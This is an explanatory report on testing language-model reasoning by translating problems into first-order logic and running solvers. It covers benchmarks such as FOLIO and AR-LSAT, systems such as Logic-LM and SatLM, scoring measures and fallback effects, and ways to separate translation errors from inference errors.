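# Testing language-model reasoning by translating problems into formal logic and running a solver

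## What is being tested, and what does a reader need to know first?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have to handle questions whose answers follow from a given text by logic alone. In one family of tests of this ability, the model first translates the text into formulas of formal logic. Researchers call this automatic translation from ordinary to formal language autoformalization. A solver, which is any program that decides by fixed rules what follows from formulas, then derives the answer.

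Separating translation from inference helps identify why a model gave a wrong answer. Suppose a text states that all nurses are trained and that Ana is a nurse, and a model answers that nobody can tell whether Ana is trained. The model may have read the rule backwards, as "all trained people are nurses", or it may have read both sentences correctly and failed to combine them. The answer alone is not enough to tell which happened. When the model has to write formulas, a mistake in turning the text into formulas is a translation error, and a mistake in deriving the answer from correctly translated premises is an inference error.

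Right answers are also weak evidence that a model can reason. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, point out that a model may retrieve an answer memorized from its training data or exploit an accidental pattern in the questions.

A later revision of *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) sorts by hand the wrong answers that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave on a set of expert-written logic problems. It attributes about 65 percent of them to trouble building a long chain of reasoning, 25 percent to a faulty step within the chain, 5 percent to sentences too complex for the model to understand, and 5 percent to shortcuts through common knowledge. By that count, misunderstood sentences are a minor problem. Yet when GPT-4 translated the problems into formulas and a program did the inference, 63.8 percent of the labels were right, against 64.2 percent when GPT-4 answered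 directly from the text. If nearly all the errors had come from inference, handing it to a program should have raised the score considerably. More elaborate translation systems did raise it, to between 73 and 78 percent. The findings do not contradict each other, because a model can understand a sentence and still write a bad formula for it, but the diagnosis depends on the method.

### Formulas and what follows from them

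The formal language in most of these tests is first-order logic. It has names for individuals, such as *ana*, and predicates for properties and relations, such as *Nurse* or *Trained*. Connectives join statements: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Two quantifiers, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"), make general claims. The list of predicates, functions and names that a set of formulas may use is its signature. With the signature *Nurse*, *Trained*, *ana* and *ben*, the text about Ana becomes:

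- ∀x (Nurse(x) → Trained(x))
- Nurse(ana)

The rule is "for every x, if x is a nurse, then x is trained". It does not constrain people who are not nurses.

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Logicians make "whenever" precise with structures. A structure is a collection of objects and a specification of which objects each predicate applies to. Premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every structure where all the premises are true. For example, "Ana is a nurse" and "every nurse is trained" entail Trained(ana), because any structure that satisfies both premises includes Ana among the nurses and every nurse among the trained. These premises do not entail Trained(ben), as two structures show. Ana is the only nurse in both, but only Ana is trained in the first, while Ana and Ben are both trained in the second. The premises hold in both structures,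 but Trained(ben) is false in the first and true in the second.

This gives the three labels that most of the tests use:

- True: the premises entail the conclusion.
- False: the premises entail the negation of the conclusion.
- Uncertain (some datasets write "Unknown"): the premises entail neither.

So "Ana is trained" is True, "Ana is not trained" is False, and "Ben is trained" is Uncertain. The scheme works only if the premises do not contradict one another, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion and its negation.

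Newcomers often confuse "not provable" with "false". Nothing in the text supports the claim that Ben is trained, but nothing rules it out. Ben may be a nurse without the text saying so, or he may be a trained plumber. Whether to count an unprovable statement as false is a convention, and *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) provides a version of its dataset for each choice. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that a system cannot prove counts as false, so "Ben is trained" is false. This makes sense for a complete record such as a train timetable, where no 9:15 listed means there is no 9:15. Under the open-world assumption, the premises may be incomplete, and a statement is false only if its negation follows from them. The procedure for the open-world version looks for the statement among everything that follows from the text, then for its negation, and answers Unknown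 if it finds neither. The examples below use the open-world convention.

### What a solver does with the nurses

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used the theorem prover Prover9 for problems in first-order logic. Prover9 first rewrites the formulas as clauses, which are statements joined by "or". The nurse rule becomes ¬Nurse(x) ∨ Trained(x), meaning that everyone either is not a nurse or is trained. Prover9 then applies a rule called resolution. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, resolution combines the two clauses into a new one without that pair.

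To test "Ana is trained", the prover assumes the opposite, ¬Trained(ana), and looks for a contradiction. Resolution with the nurse rule yields ¬Nurse(ana), which contradicts the premise Nurse(ana), so the premises entail that Ana is trained. For Ben, assuming ¬Trained(ben) yields ¬Nurse(ben), but the search stops there because Nurse(ben) is not a premise. The prover must then test "Ben is not trained" by assuming Trained(ben). That leads to no contradiction either, so the label is Uncertain.

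A satisfiability solver such as Microsoft's Z3 tests entailment differently, by searching for a way to make a set of formulas true together. If it proves that the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true, the premises entail the conclusion. This method suits puzzles about arrangements, such as one from the US law school admission test that appears in *AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021). In it, seven directors each serve on committee X or committee Y under rules such as "If A serves on X, then B serves on Y". To determine whether a statement *could* be true, the solver looks for one arrangement that obeys all the rules and makes the statement true. A statement *must* be true if it holds in every permitted arrangement, which means the rules entail it.

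No program can settle every question of entailment in first-order logic, and a prover may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Han and colleagues wrote their problems so that their inference engine always reaches an answer, given enough time and memory. The nurse example is far too small to have this problem.

Now suppose the model makes a mistake in the translation. It might reverse the rule to ∀x (Trained(x) → Nurse(x)), or leave out one of the premises. The solver then works just as correctly on the wrong formulas:

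| Premises that the solver receives | Trained(ana) | Trained(ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises, correctly translated | True | Uncertain |
| Rule reversed, Nurse(ana) kept | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Rule dropped, Nurse(ana) kept | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Nurse(ana) dropped, rule kept | Uncertain | Uncertain |

With the reversed rule, the solver can't conclude anything from Ana being a nurse, because the rule now applies only to people already known to be trained. With a premise missing, the solver lacks a step it needs to get from "Ana" to "trained". The question about Ana exposes the fault in all three cases, because the correct label is True. The question about Ben exposes none of the faults, so every translation in the table would get full marks on a test made up only of questions like that one.

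### What the solver guarantees

A sound solver guarantees that its answer follows from the formulas, but it cannot check whether the formulas match the text. Pan and colleagues say the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The method therefore needs the model to produce a faithful translation, one whose formulas carry the meaning of the text with nothing added, dropped or changed.

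The reason is more basic than a missing feature in today's solvers: the English-looking names help human readers but have no effect on the results. Replacing *Nurse* with *P* and *Trained* with *Q* throughout would leave every result in the table the same. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, using a formula about a cube. Nothing in the formula determines that the predicate *Cube* means "is a cube" rather than "is a room". They conclude that nobody can judge a formula faithful until someone has fixed what its symbols mean.

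One sentence may have several acceptable translations. For "Every student passed some exam", Brunello and colleagues compare a version in which passing is a relation between a student and an exam with a version that uses a single predicate, *PassedSomeExam*. Both are acceptable for the sentence alone. But if the next sentence names the exam that a student passed, the single-predicate version cannot express this, because it doesn't represent individual exams. The quality of a translation therefore depends partly on the rest of the text and on the questions that will be asked about it.

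*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2026) defines the task with a related distinction between the standard a translation should meet and the check a computer can run. The standard is that the translation means the same as the original in the respects that matter for the job, and the check only approximates this. Comparing the solver's label with the correct label is one such check, and the table shows how a bad translation can pass it.

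Having the model translate and the solver infer still makes errors easier to locate. Because a sound solver makes only valid inferences, a wrong answer points to the translation, unless the benchmark's label is wrong or the problem relies on knowledge that the text doesn't state.

### From semantic parsing to logic puzzles

Attempts to translate language into logic by machine are much older than language models. Early artificial intelligence researchers wrote programs that represented sentences formally to answer questions about them. Their work grew into semantic parsing, which translates ordinary language into formal representations of meaning, including logic, database queries and computer programs. Mensfelt and colleagues treat autoformalization as the special case of semantic parsing in which the target language has a precise meaning and supports proof. Older systems for translating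 language into logic relied largely on hand-written rules. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models*, say these systems were hard to scale to real applications because ordinary language is complex.

The word "autoformalization" comes from mathematics, where it appeared in 2018. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but only after somebody has rewritten it in the language of a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean. This is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a system that learned to do the rewriting could acquire general reasoning ability in the process. A 2019 draft of the paper starts from a simple design with two parts, a reasoning engine and a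 module that translates informal statements into formal ones. Today's tests divide the work between the same two parts. The draft also lists filtering out bad translations as one of the proposal's weakest points, since a system that trains on its own mistranslations may get steadily worse.

Language models made the translation module practical. The survey *Thinking Machines* (2025) credits Yuhuai Wu and colleagues with the first systematic attempt, in 2022. They showed the models PaLM and Codex a few worked examples and asked them to translate mathematics problems into Isabelle. A manual check of 150 competition problems found that Codex had translated 38 correctly, or 25.3 percent. One of the 38 was from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad and asks for a proof that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. In its translation, Codex assumed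 that such a function exists and made a contradiction the statement to prove.

The formalization of mathematics has advanced a lot since then. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes AI agents that work interactively inside Isabelle and formalize whole proofs about programming languages, some written by human experts and some by AI. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) report "amazing progress" during 2025. They also note that people checked and corrected the translations, and the first challenge they list for large-scale work is whether the formal version matches the original.

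In 2023, systems such as Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC extended the approach from mathematics to everyday reasoning. Pan and colleagues, who built Logic-LM, expected this to be hard. Mathematical problems are mostly about numbers and are fairly easy to put into symbols, whereas translating a logic puzzle about people and objects often requires common sense.

### The recurring datasets

Five collections appear often in this research. They differ in where their sentences come from and in whether they supply reference formulas, which a benchmark offers as the correct translations of its sentences.

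FOLIO contains 1,430 conclusions to judge against 487 sets of premises on real-life topics. People trained in logic wrote the premises and conclusions and supplied the reference formulas. In one problem, the premises list the six kinds of wild turkey and rule out five of them for a turkey called Tom. The conclusion that Tom is the sixth kind is labeled True, and the conclusion that somebody called Joey is a wild turkey is labeled Unknown.

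ProofWriter consists of short texts that a program generated from logical rules. The texts contain sentences such as "If someone is young and not kind then they are big", and the questions need up to five steps of inference.

Saparov and He's PrOntoQA dataset is also artificial. Each problem repeats the nurse inference, going from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore", and then through further categories. Many of the categories are fictional, so a model cannot answer from what it already knows about animals.

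The committee puzzle above comes from AR-LSAT, a dataset of 2,046 multiple-choice questions from law school admission tests given from 1991 to 2016. Zhong and colleagues describe the task as extracting rules from the passage and then deducing which arrangements obey them, so it was already divided into translation and inference before anyone applied today's language models to it. The dataset does not include reference formulas.

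MALLS contains single sentences paired with formulas, rather than puzzles. The first version had 34,000 pairs, all generated by GPT-4, and later filtering reduced it to about 28,000. Yang and colleagues checked the grammar of every formula but checked only loosely whether it matched its sentence, so they call the labels "silver". They recommend using MALLS for training and a human-checked collection for evaluation.

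## How is such a test run and scored, step by step?

Logic-LM, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is a useful example of the procedure because many later systems change only one or two of its steps. The researchers prompt a language model with the grammar of a formal language and a few problems already translated into it. Each formula in these examples appears next to the sentence it translates, so that the model learns to match the two. The model then translates a new problem in the same format.

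In one of their examples, Karen binge-watches any Netflix show that is popular, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that she does not download. Is it popular? GPT-4 wrote these formulas, among others (↔ means "if and only if"):

- ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))
- ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))
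- NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)
- Conclusion: Popular(blackMirror)

A parser first checks the syntax: whether the brackets match, for instance. The solver then tries to derive the conclusion from the premises and fails. It tries the negation next and succeeds. Karen does not download "Black Mirror", so she does not binge-watch it, so it cannot be popular. A simple rule turns this result into the label False. (The second formula also implies that Karen downloads nothing except Netflix shows. The text doesn't say that, but it makes no difference to this question.)

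When the formulas do not run, Logic-LM sends them back to the model with the solver's error message and examples of common mistakes and their corrections. This repair step, which Pan and colleagues call self-refinement, repeats until the formulas run or the model runs out of attempts. If a problem still has no runnable translation, the model falls back on chain of thought, meaning that it reasons step by step in prose. This fallback greatly affects the scores.

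### Four formal languages and their solvers

Pan and colleagues matched the formal language to the type of problem. Four of their five datasets appeared in the previous section. The fifth, LogicalDeduction, consists of puzzles about the order of a few objects, such as books on a shelf.

| Formal language | Sentence | Translation | Solver | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | All red people are young | Red(x, True) → Young(x, True) | Pyke | PrOntoQA, ProofWriter |
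| First-order logic | All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine | ∀x (Drinks(x) → Dependent(x)) | Prover9 | FOLIO |
| Constraint satisfaction | The blue book is to the right of the yellow book | blue_book > yellow_book | python-constraint | LogicalDeduction |
| Satisfiability | Kanze is not assigned to Spain | assigned(Kanze) != Spain | Z3 | AR-LSAT |

Pyke stores facts and if-then rules, and works forward from the facts or backward from the query. Its predicates carry a truth value as an extra argument, which the query leaves as a variable for Pyke to fill in. For example, given the query ConductElectricity(Nail, x), Pyke may return "True" for x. If the statement being tested was that nails do not conduct electricity, its label is then False. If Pyke finds no value, the label is Unknown.

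With python-constraint, each object becomes a variable with a short list of permitted values, such as positions 1 to 5. The solver returns every assignment that satisfies all the constraints, and a small program checks which answer option fits. Z3 tests the answer options of a law school question one at a time. If the question is which intern *cannot* be assigned to Tuscany, the right option is the intern whom no permitted arrangement places there.

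Each dataset came with its own formal language, so a low score may reflect hard texts, a language the model writes badly, or both.

### The measures, and what the fallback adds

Researchers usually report up to three numbers:

- Execution rate: the share of all problems whose translation the solver can run.
- Executed accuracy: the share of right answers among the problems whose translation ran.
- Overall accuracy: the share of right answers among all problems.

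If a failed translation counts as a wrong answer, overall accuracy is the execution rate multiplied by the executed accuracy, as Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, set out. With a fallback there is a second term. Write r for the execution rate, a for the executed accuracy, and f for the fallback's accuracy on the problems that did not run. Then

overall accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × f.

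Pan and colleagues' 2023 results for GPT-4, before any repair, show how much the second term can matter. On FOLIO the execution rate was 79.9 percent, the executed accuracy 80.4 percent and the overall accuracy 78.9 percent. On AR-LSAT the same three figures were 32.6, 60.0 and 43.0 percent. The test sets have 204 and 230 problems, so the percentages convert into counts:

| | FOLIO | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|
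| Translations that ran | 163 of 204 | 75 of 230 |
| Right answers from the solver | 131 of 163 | 45 of 75 |
| Right answers from the fallback | 30 of 41 | 54 of 155 |
| Overall accuracy, failures count as wrong | 64.2% | 19.6% |
| Overall accuracy, failures answered by random guess (expected) | 70.9% | 33.0% |
| Overall accuracy, chain-of-thought fallback (as published) | 78.9% | 43.0% |
| Chain of thought alone, no solver | 70.6% | 35.1% |

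On AR-LSAT, the solver supplied about 19.6 of Logic-LM's 43.0 points. Prose reasoning supplied the other 23.5, more than half of a score published as the result of a solver-based method. Without this fallback, Logic-LM would have scored below plain chain of thought on both datasets, and no better than random guessing among the five options on AR-LSAT.

If the fallback gave the same answers as the chain-of-thought baseline, the solver did clearly better than prose reasoning on the problems where the translation ran. On AR-LSAT, chain of thought alone got about 81 problems right, and 54 of those were among the problems that went to the fallback. That leaves about 27 right answers on the 75 problems that the solver handled, where the solver got 45. On FOLIO, the same subtraction gives about 114 right answers for prose and 131 for the solver, out of 163. However, most of the AR-LSAT translations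 didn't run.

The fallback also affects the scores of systems other than Logic-LM. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several systems with and without a chain-of-thought fallback. On AR-LSAT, CLOVER, a later system, scores 62.8 percent with the fallback and 46.8 percent without it, using GPT-4o. On ProofWriter, where nearly every translation runs, the fallback adds less than a point to either system's score. Anyone reporting a headline score therefore has to state the fallback rule, and comparing two systems means little unless both use the same rule. The score without a fallback is the relevant one for measuring translation.

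Executed accuracy covers only the problems whose translations ran, so a system that translates only the easy problems can score very high. Two systems with different execution rates are scored on different sets of problems, which makes their executed accuracies hard to compare.

The execution rate depends on what counts as a successful run. Ni and colleagues count a translation as valid only if it executes and singles out exactly one answer option. By that standard, GPT-4o with a single attempt on AR-LSAT has an execution rate of 44.6 percent and an executed accuracy (the share of successful runs that give the right answer) of 89.4 percent. In another test with the same model, dataset and number of attempts, they appear to count every program that finished without an error, and the figures are 97.4 and 46.9 percent. Overall accuracy differs much less, at 39.9 and 45.7 percent.

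### Why repair helps less than it seems to

Repair makes more translations run. With GPT-4, it raised Logic-LM's execution rate from 79.9 to 85.8 percent on FOLIO and from 32.6 to 39.8 percent on AR-LSAT. Accuracy on the translations that ran fell slightly, from 80.4 to 79.9 percent on FOLIO and from 60.0 to 58.8 percent on AR-LSAT. When Pan and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of repair on FOLIO, the execution rate rose with every round, but accuracy soon levelled off.

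This is because error messages can flag an invalid formula but not a valid one that mistranslates the problem. In one FOLIO problem, GPT-4 translated "Subway has a rating greater than 9" as Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9. The formula has no quantifier for y, so it is not valid and the solver can report the fault. In an ordering puzzle about a golf tournament, where position 1 is first place, GPT-4 translated "Dan finished above Eve" as Dan > Eve instead of Dan < Eve. Dan > Eve is still a valid constraint, so the solver ran without an error and the answer was wrong. Repair can't fix this mistake, because it starts only when the solver reports an error.

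Repair can also introduce mistakes. Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna (2024), in *Logic-LM++*, describe a problem containing the sentence "No young person teaches". GPT-4's first set of formulas had a syntax error. The repaired set ran, but it now meant that all young people teach. The solver cannot judge whether formulas match the meaning of the text, so Logic-LM++ has the model compare the old and new formulas with the text and keep the old ones unless the new ones are better. On FOLIO this raised GPT-4's executed accuracy from 79.9 to 85.8 percent. The execution rate moved by less than a point, so the gain came from choosing formulas that better matched the text.

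Judging from the increase in the solver's right answers on FOLIO, roughly 73 percent of the GPT-4 translations that repair made runnable gave the right label. The chain-of-thought fallback also got about 73 percent of the untranslatable problems right, so repair on FOLIO mostly replaced chain-of-thought answers with equally accurate solver answers. On AR-LSAT, about half of the repaired translations gave the right answer, against 35 percent for the fallback, which is a small but real gain.

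Weaker models gain more. GPT-3.5's execution rate on FOLIO rose from 66.7 to 84.3 percent, and its executed accuracy rose from 61.8 to 64.3 percent, so many of its failed translations were evidently wrong only in syntax. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly reports that retries after syntax errors help smaller models most, and that they help more with the logic programming language Prolog than with Python, which larger models usually write correctly the first time.

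Other ways of reducing syntax errors also do little to improve accuracy. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that forces a small model, Llama 2 7B, to write only what the solver's grammar permits. The error rate fell from 17.8 to 1.5 percent, but accuracy rose only from 48.5 to 54.5 percent. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested seven models and found that more detailed error messages reduced syntax errors without improving overall accuracy.

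Outside logic puzzles, too, solver code can run without error and still misstate the problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of models that turn business-style optimization problems into solver code, estimates that error messages address only 21 to 31 percent of failures. On one set of composite problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that yielded a feasible solution 91.1 percent of the time but formulated the problem correctly only 0.5 percent of the time.

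One result that seems to show too much repair doing harm deserves caution. Ni and colleagues varied the maximum number of repair rounds for GPT-4o on AR-LSAT:

| Repair rounds allowed | Execution rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 36.5% |

They conclude that two rounds are best, but their results don't establish this. A third round changes only the programs that still fail after two, about six out of 230, yet right answers fell by 21. The second round made only about two more programs run, but right answers rose by 13. Most of these swings must come from the model writing different translations each time the experiment was run. The rise in execution rate is still believable.

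### The same model with a different solver

Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, gave the same problems to the same models and changed only the solver and its language. This let them separate the difficulty of a dataset from the difficulty of its formal language, which isn't possible with Logic-LM's results. They used one worked example per prompt and no fallback, and repaired only one recurring bracket error in the code for Z3. Each cell below gives the execution rate, then the overall accuracy.

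| Model and dataset | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ProofWriter (open-world) | 75.0 / 74.2 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 99.8 / 79.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, ProofWriter (open-world) | 93.0 / 91.0 | 86.8 / 62.5 | 49.3 / 36.7 |
| GPT-4o, FOLIO | 40.0 / 36.0 | 84.0 / 66.5 | cannot run |

The best solver depends on the model. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o scores 21 points higher with Prover9 than with Z3, while Gemini scores 28 points lower. Someone who compared the two models using only Prover9 would conclude that GPT-4o is far better at this task, but using only Z3, they would conclude that Gemini is better.

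Translations also fail in different ways depending on the solver. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o's code for Z3 failed to run on a quarter of the problems, but when it ran, it was almost always right. Its translations for Pyke nearly always ran, but a fifth of them gave wrong answers. On FOLIO, GPT-4o's executed accuracy is 90 percent with Z3 and 79 percent with Prover9, although Prover9 solved almost twice as many problems. Z3 looks more accurate because of the selection effect described earlier, since it ran on fewer than half as many problems as Prover9.

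Pyke cannot handle FOLIO because it has no built-in way to express "either … or, and not both" and offers little support for "there exists". These are limits of the formal language and don't reflect how well the model understood the text.

Small quirks can also have large effects. When Lam and colleagues reran an older experiment with GPT-3.5 and Z3 on ProofWriter, the execution rate had dropped from 99 to 20 percent because the model had started leaving out a closing bracket after "Forall". They corrected this error by hand in their own tests, because earlier researchers had not run into it. A score can collapse after a company updates its model, even if the model reads and reasons as well as before.

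Beiser, Penz and Musliu ran a larger comparison, with seven models and no fallback. Averaged over PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, overall accuracy was 65.3 percent with ordinary first-order notation, 60.4 percent with the notation of a Python toolkit called NLTK, 53.9 percent with answer set programming (a rule-based language for search problems) and 45.8 percent with Pyke. The five-point gap between the first two may be chance, since the standard errors are two to three points. If it is real, it comes from notation alone, because both express the same logic and are solved by Prover9. The gap between first-order logic and Pyke is too large to be chance.

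Some errors are specific to one formal language. Answer set programming has two kinds of negation, one for "this is false" and one for "nothing shows this to be true". Models confused them and combined them in ways the grammar forbids. In Pyke code, they left out line breaks. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, compared Pyke with answer set programming using the small model GPT-4o-mini and found differences in overall accuracy of up to 53 points, though the prompts also varied in how much explanatory context they included.

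The treatment of unprovable statements also affects the score. A correct translation of a PrOntoQA problem gives the same answer under the open-world and closed-world conventions, but a translation with a missing rule may not. A closed-world solver treats its failure to prove "Tom is a cat" as proof that Tom is not one, so a gap in the translation can produce a definite answer. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, took 440 problems that had come out wrong, corrected only the syntax and scored them both ways. Accuracy was 53 percent under the open-world convention and 17 percent under the closed-world one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the closed-world convention, since a closed-world solver had produced the original wrong answers.

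### Contradictions, ambiguous answers and limits

Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so a mistranslation that makes the premises contradict each other can distort the score. A program that tests the conclusion first and stops when it finds a proof will return True for every question about such premises, and some of those answers will be correct by luck. Always testing the negation too exposes the problem, because if both the conclusion and its negation follow, the premises are contradictory and no label is justified.

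When using Z3, Lam and colleagues treat this outcome as a failure to execute. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, likewise counts contradictory results as "invalid", together with code that still fails after three rounds of repair. The invalid share ranged from zero for Claude to 28.7 percent for Llama. Claude still misclassified 25.5 percent of the cases, so passing the check doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Reporting contradictions separately from syntax errors would be better, since a contradiction is usually a detectable error in meaning.

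When a multiple-choice question has exactly one right answer, a program can also check that the translation gives exactly one. In the golf puzzle, the right answer is that Eve finished third. With the sign reversed, three finishing orders satisfy the constraints, and either Rob or Amy could be third. Logic-LM answered Rob. A program that looked for an answer true in all three orders would have found none and could have rejected the translation.

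Ni and colleagues' system, which builds on this idea, writes 20 translations of each problem, discards any that leave no answer option or more than one, and takes a majority vote among the rest. On AR-LSAT with GPT-4, discarding these translations raised accuracy from 45.1 to 78.4 percent. Voting among all 20 had hardly helped, because many of the extra translations ran but were contradictory or ambiguous. The check relies on knowing that exactly one option is right, which is true of an exam but often false elsewhere. A score based on 20 filtered attempts also measures the whole system, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a score for a single translation.

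A prover that stops at its time limit has found no proof, but one may exist. If researchers record the result as Uncertain, the model gets credit whenever that happens to be the correct label. They should instead count a timeout as a failure to execute, and report the time limit and how often the solver reached it. Timeouts are rare in most of these tests. Ni and colleagues gave Z3 30 seconds per program and saw one timeout in 4,600 runs with GPT-4o, and Beiser and colleagues never needed more than 60 seconds. Timeouts are a greater concern in harder mathematics. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025), which concerns problems about motion, allows three minutes and lists timeouts as a separate outcome because the solver's work can grow very quickly with the size of the formulas.

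The limit on the model's output can matter far more than the limit on the solver. Beiser and colleagues first allowed every model 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, per answer. That was enough for ordinary chat models, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, often reached the limit before it had finished the translation. Its average accuracy with first-order logic rose from 21.1 percent to 85.5 percent when the limit was made ten times higher.

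## How can a wrong answer be traced to translation or to inference?

To find out which stage went wrong, researchers change who performs one stage and leave the other alone. The formulas can come from the model or from the benchmark's reference translations, and the inference can come from the model or from a solver. That gives four conditions:

| | The model infers | A solver infers |
|---|---|---|
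| The model's formulas | Either stage can fail | Only translation can fail |
| Reference formulas | Only inference can fail | Control: neither stage should fail |

Within a row the formulas stay the same, so a difference in accuracy comes from inference. A difference within a column comes from translation, because the inference method is the same throughout. Ordinary chain of thought does not fit in the grid, because the model writes no formulas and nobody can check how it interpreted the text.

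Suppose a problem asks whether Ana the nurse is trained, and the right answer is True. If a solver answers True from the reference formulas but Uncertain from the model's formulas, the model mistranslated something. If the model itself answers Uncertain when given the reference formulas, it made an inference error.

Running the solver on the reference formulas serves as the control. The model is not involved, so every answer should be right. When one is wrong, the benchmark has a faulty formula or label, the problem relies on unstated knowledge, or the solver could not finish. A model's failure on such a question is not evidence about the model's ability.

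Even when the control works perfectly, the reference formula may capture only one reading of an ambiguous sentence. *FOL-Proof* (2026) gives the example "Every student read a book", which has two readings:

- ∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x))): each student read some book, perhaps a different one.
- ∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x))): there is one book that all the students read.

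Only the "one book" reading entails that the students have a book in common. If the benchmark's author meant "perhaps a different one" and the model writes the formula for "one book", the grid records a translation error, even though English allows that reading.

The gaps in the grid also can't be added together, because some problems fail for both reasons. Suppose a model translates 80 of 100 problems correctly, would infer correctly on 80 of 100 if it had the right formulas, and makes the two kinds of mistake independently. If it never reaches a right answer by luck, it gets 64 right on its own. Giving its formulas to a solver raises the score to 80, a gain of 16, although the model makes inference errors on 20 problems. It also mistranslated the other four, so the solver gets them wrong too. The full gap of 20 appears only in the row with reference formulas.

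### SatLM and its three steps

*SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem solving into parsing, planning and execution. Parsing, which this report calls translation, turns the text into constraints and a query. Planning works out which steps lead from the constraints to the answer, and execution carries them out. Together they make up inference.

In one example from the SatLM paper, Jeff pays $560 for 6 pairs of shoes and 4 jerseys, and a jersey costs a quarter as much as a pair of shoes. The task is to find the total cost of the shoes. With chain of thought, the model translates the problem, plans the solution and carries it out, all in prose. With program-aided prompting, it writes a Python program, which has to contain a line such as "shoe price = 560 / (6 + 4 × 1/4)". The model must rearrange the equations to write that line, so it does the planning and Python only executes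 the plan. With SatLM, the model writes the two equations as the text states them and sets the total cost of the shoes as the query. The Z3 solver then does both the planning and the execution. An answer is correct relative to the constraints if every assignment of values that satisfies them gives the query that same value.

The main experiments used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code. Ye and colleagues also had the model write the constraints and then solve them itself in prose, to separate the solver's contribution from that of the constraints. They ran this version on three datasets. GSM consists of grade-school mathematics problems. GSM-SYS is a set of 547 such problems, selected by a text search, whose human-written solutions set up equations. A check of a tenth of them found that about 80 percent involved systems of equations. CLUTRR consists of short family stories,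 each with a question about how two people are related.

| What the model writes, and who solves it | GSM-SYS | GSM | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.0% | 22.2% | 41.2% |
| Chain of thought | 46.5% | 62.7% | 40.8% |
| Program, run by an interpreter | 43.4% | 72.8% | 58.9% |
| Constraints, then answer only | 26.6% | 23.7% | 40.7% |
| Constraints, then the model's prose reasoning | 54.5% | 63.2% | 48.9% |
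| Constraints, then the solver | 69.4% | 71.7% | 68.3% |

The last two rows correspond to the top row of the grid, where the model translates the problem and either the model or a solver does the inference. On GSM-SYS, the solver scores 14.9 points higher than the model. LINC's scratchpad condition provides a similar comparison on logic problems.

That gap isolates inference only if both conditions used the same formulas, and Ye and colleagues never state that they did. They describe the prose version as taking the constraint problem as its input, which suggests identical formulas. But they also call it a two-stage chain-of-thought prompt that formulates the problem and then solves it, and their sample outputs show the constraints and the prose solution as one continuous text. Worked solutions in the prompt's examples could easily lead the model to write somewhat different constraints. The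 14.9-point gap is best read as the benefit of the solver plus an unknown, probably small, effect from differing formulas.

The gap is also a net figure, so the solver was right and the prose was wrong on at least about 81 of the 547 problems. The number is higher if the prose was sometimes right where the solver was wrong, which could happen because the model still had the original question and could ignore a bad equation.

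When the model reasoned in prose from constraints, it got 45.5 percent of GSM-SYS wrong. With the solver, 30.6 percent still failed. If the constraints were much the same in both cases, replacing the model's inference removed only about a third of the failures. Most of the remaining failures must come from errors in the constraints, apart from any caused by wrong labels. Ye and colleagues emphasize how badly the model plans, but by their numbers its translations were the larger problem.

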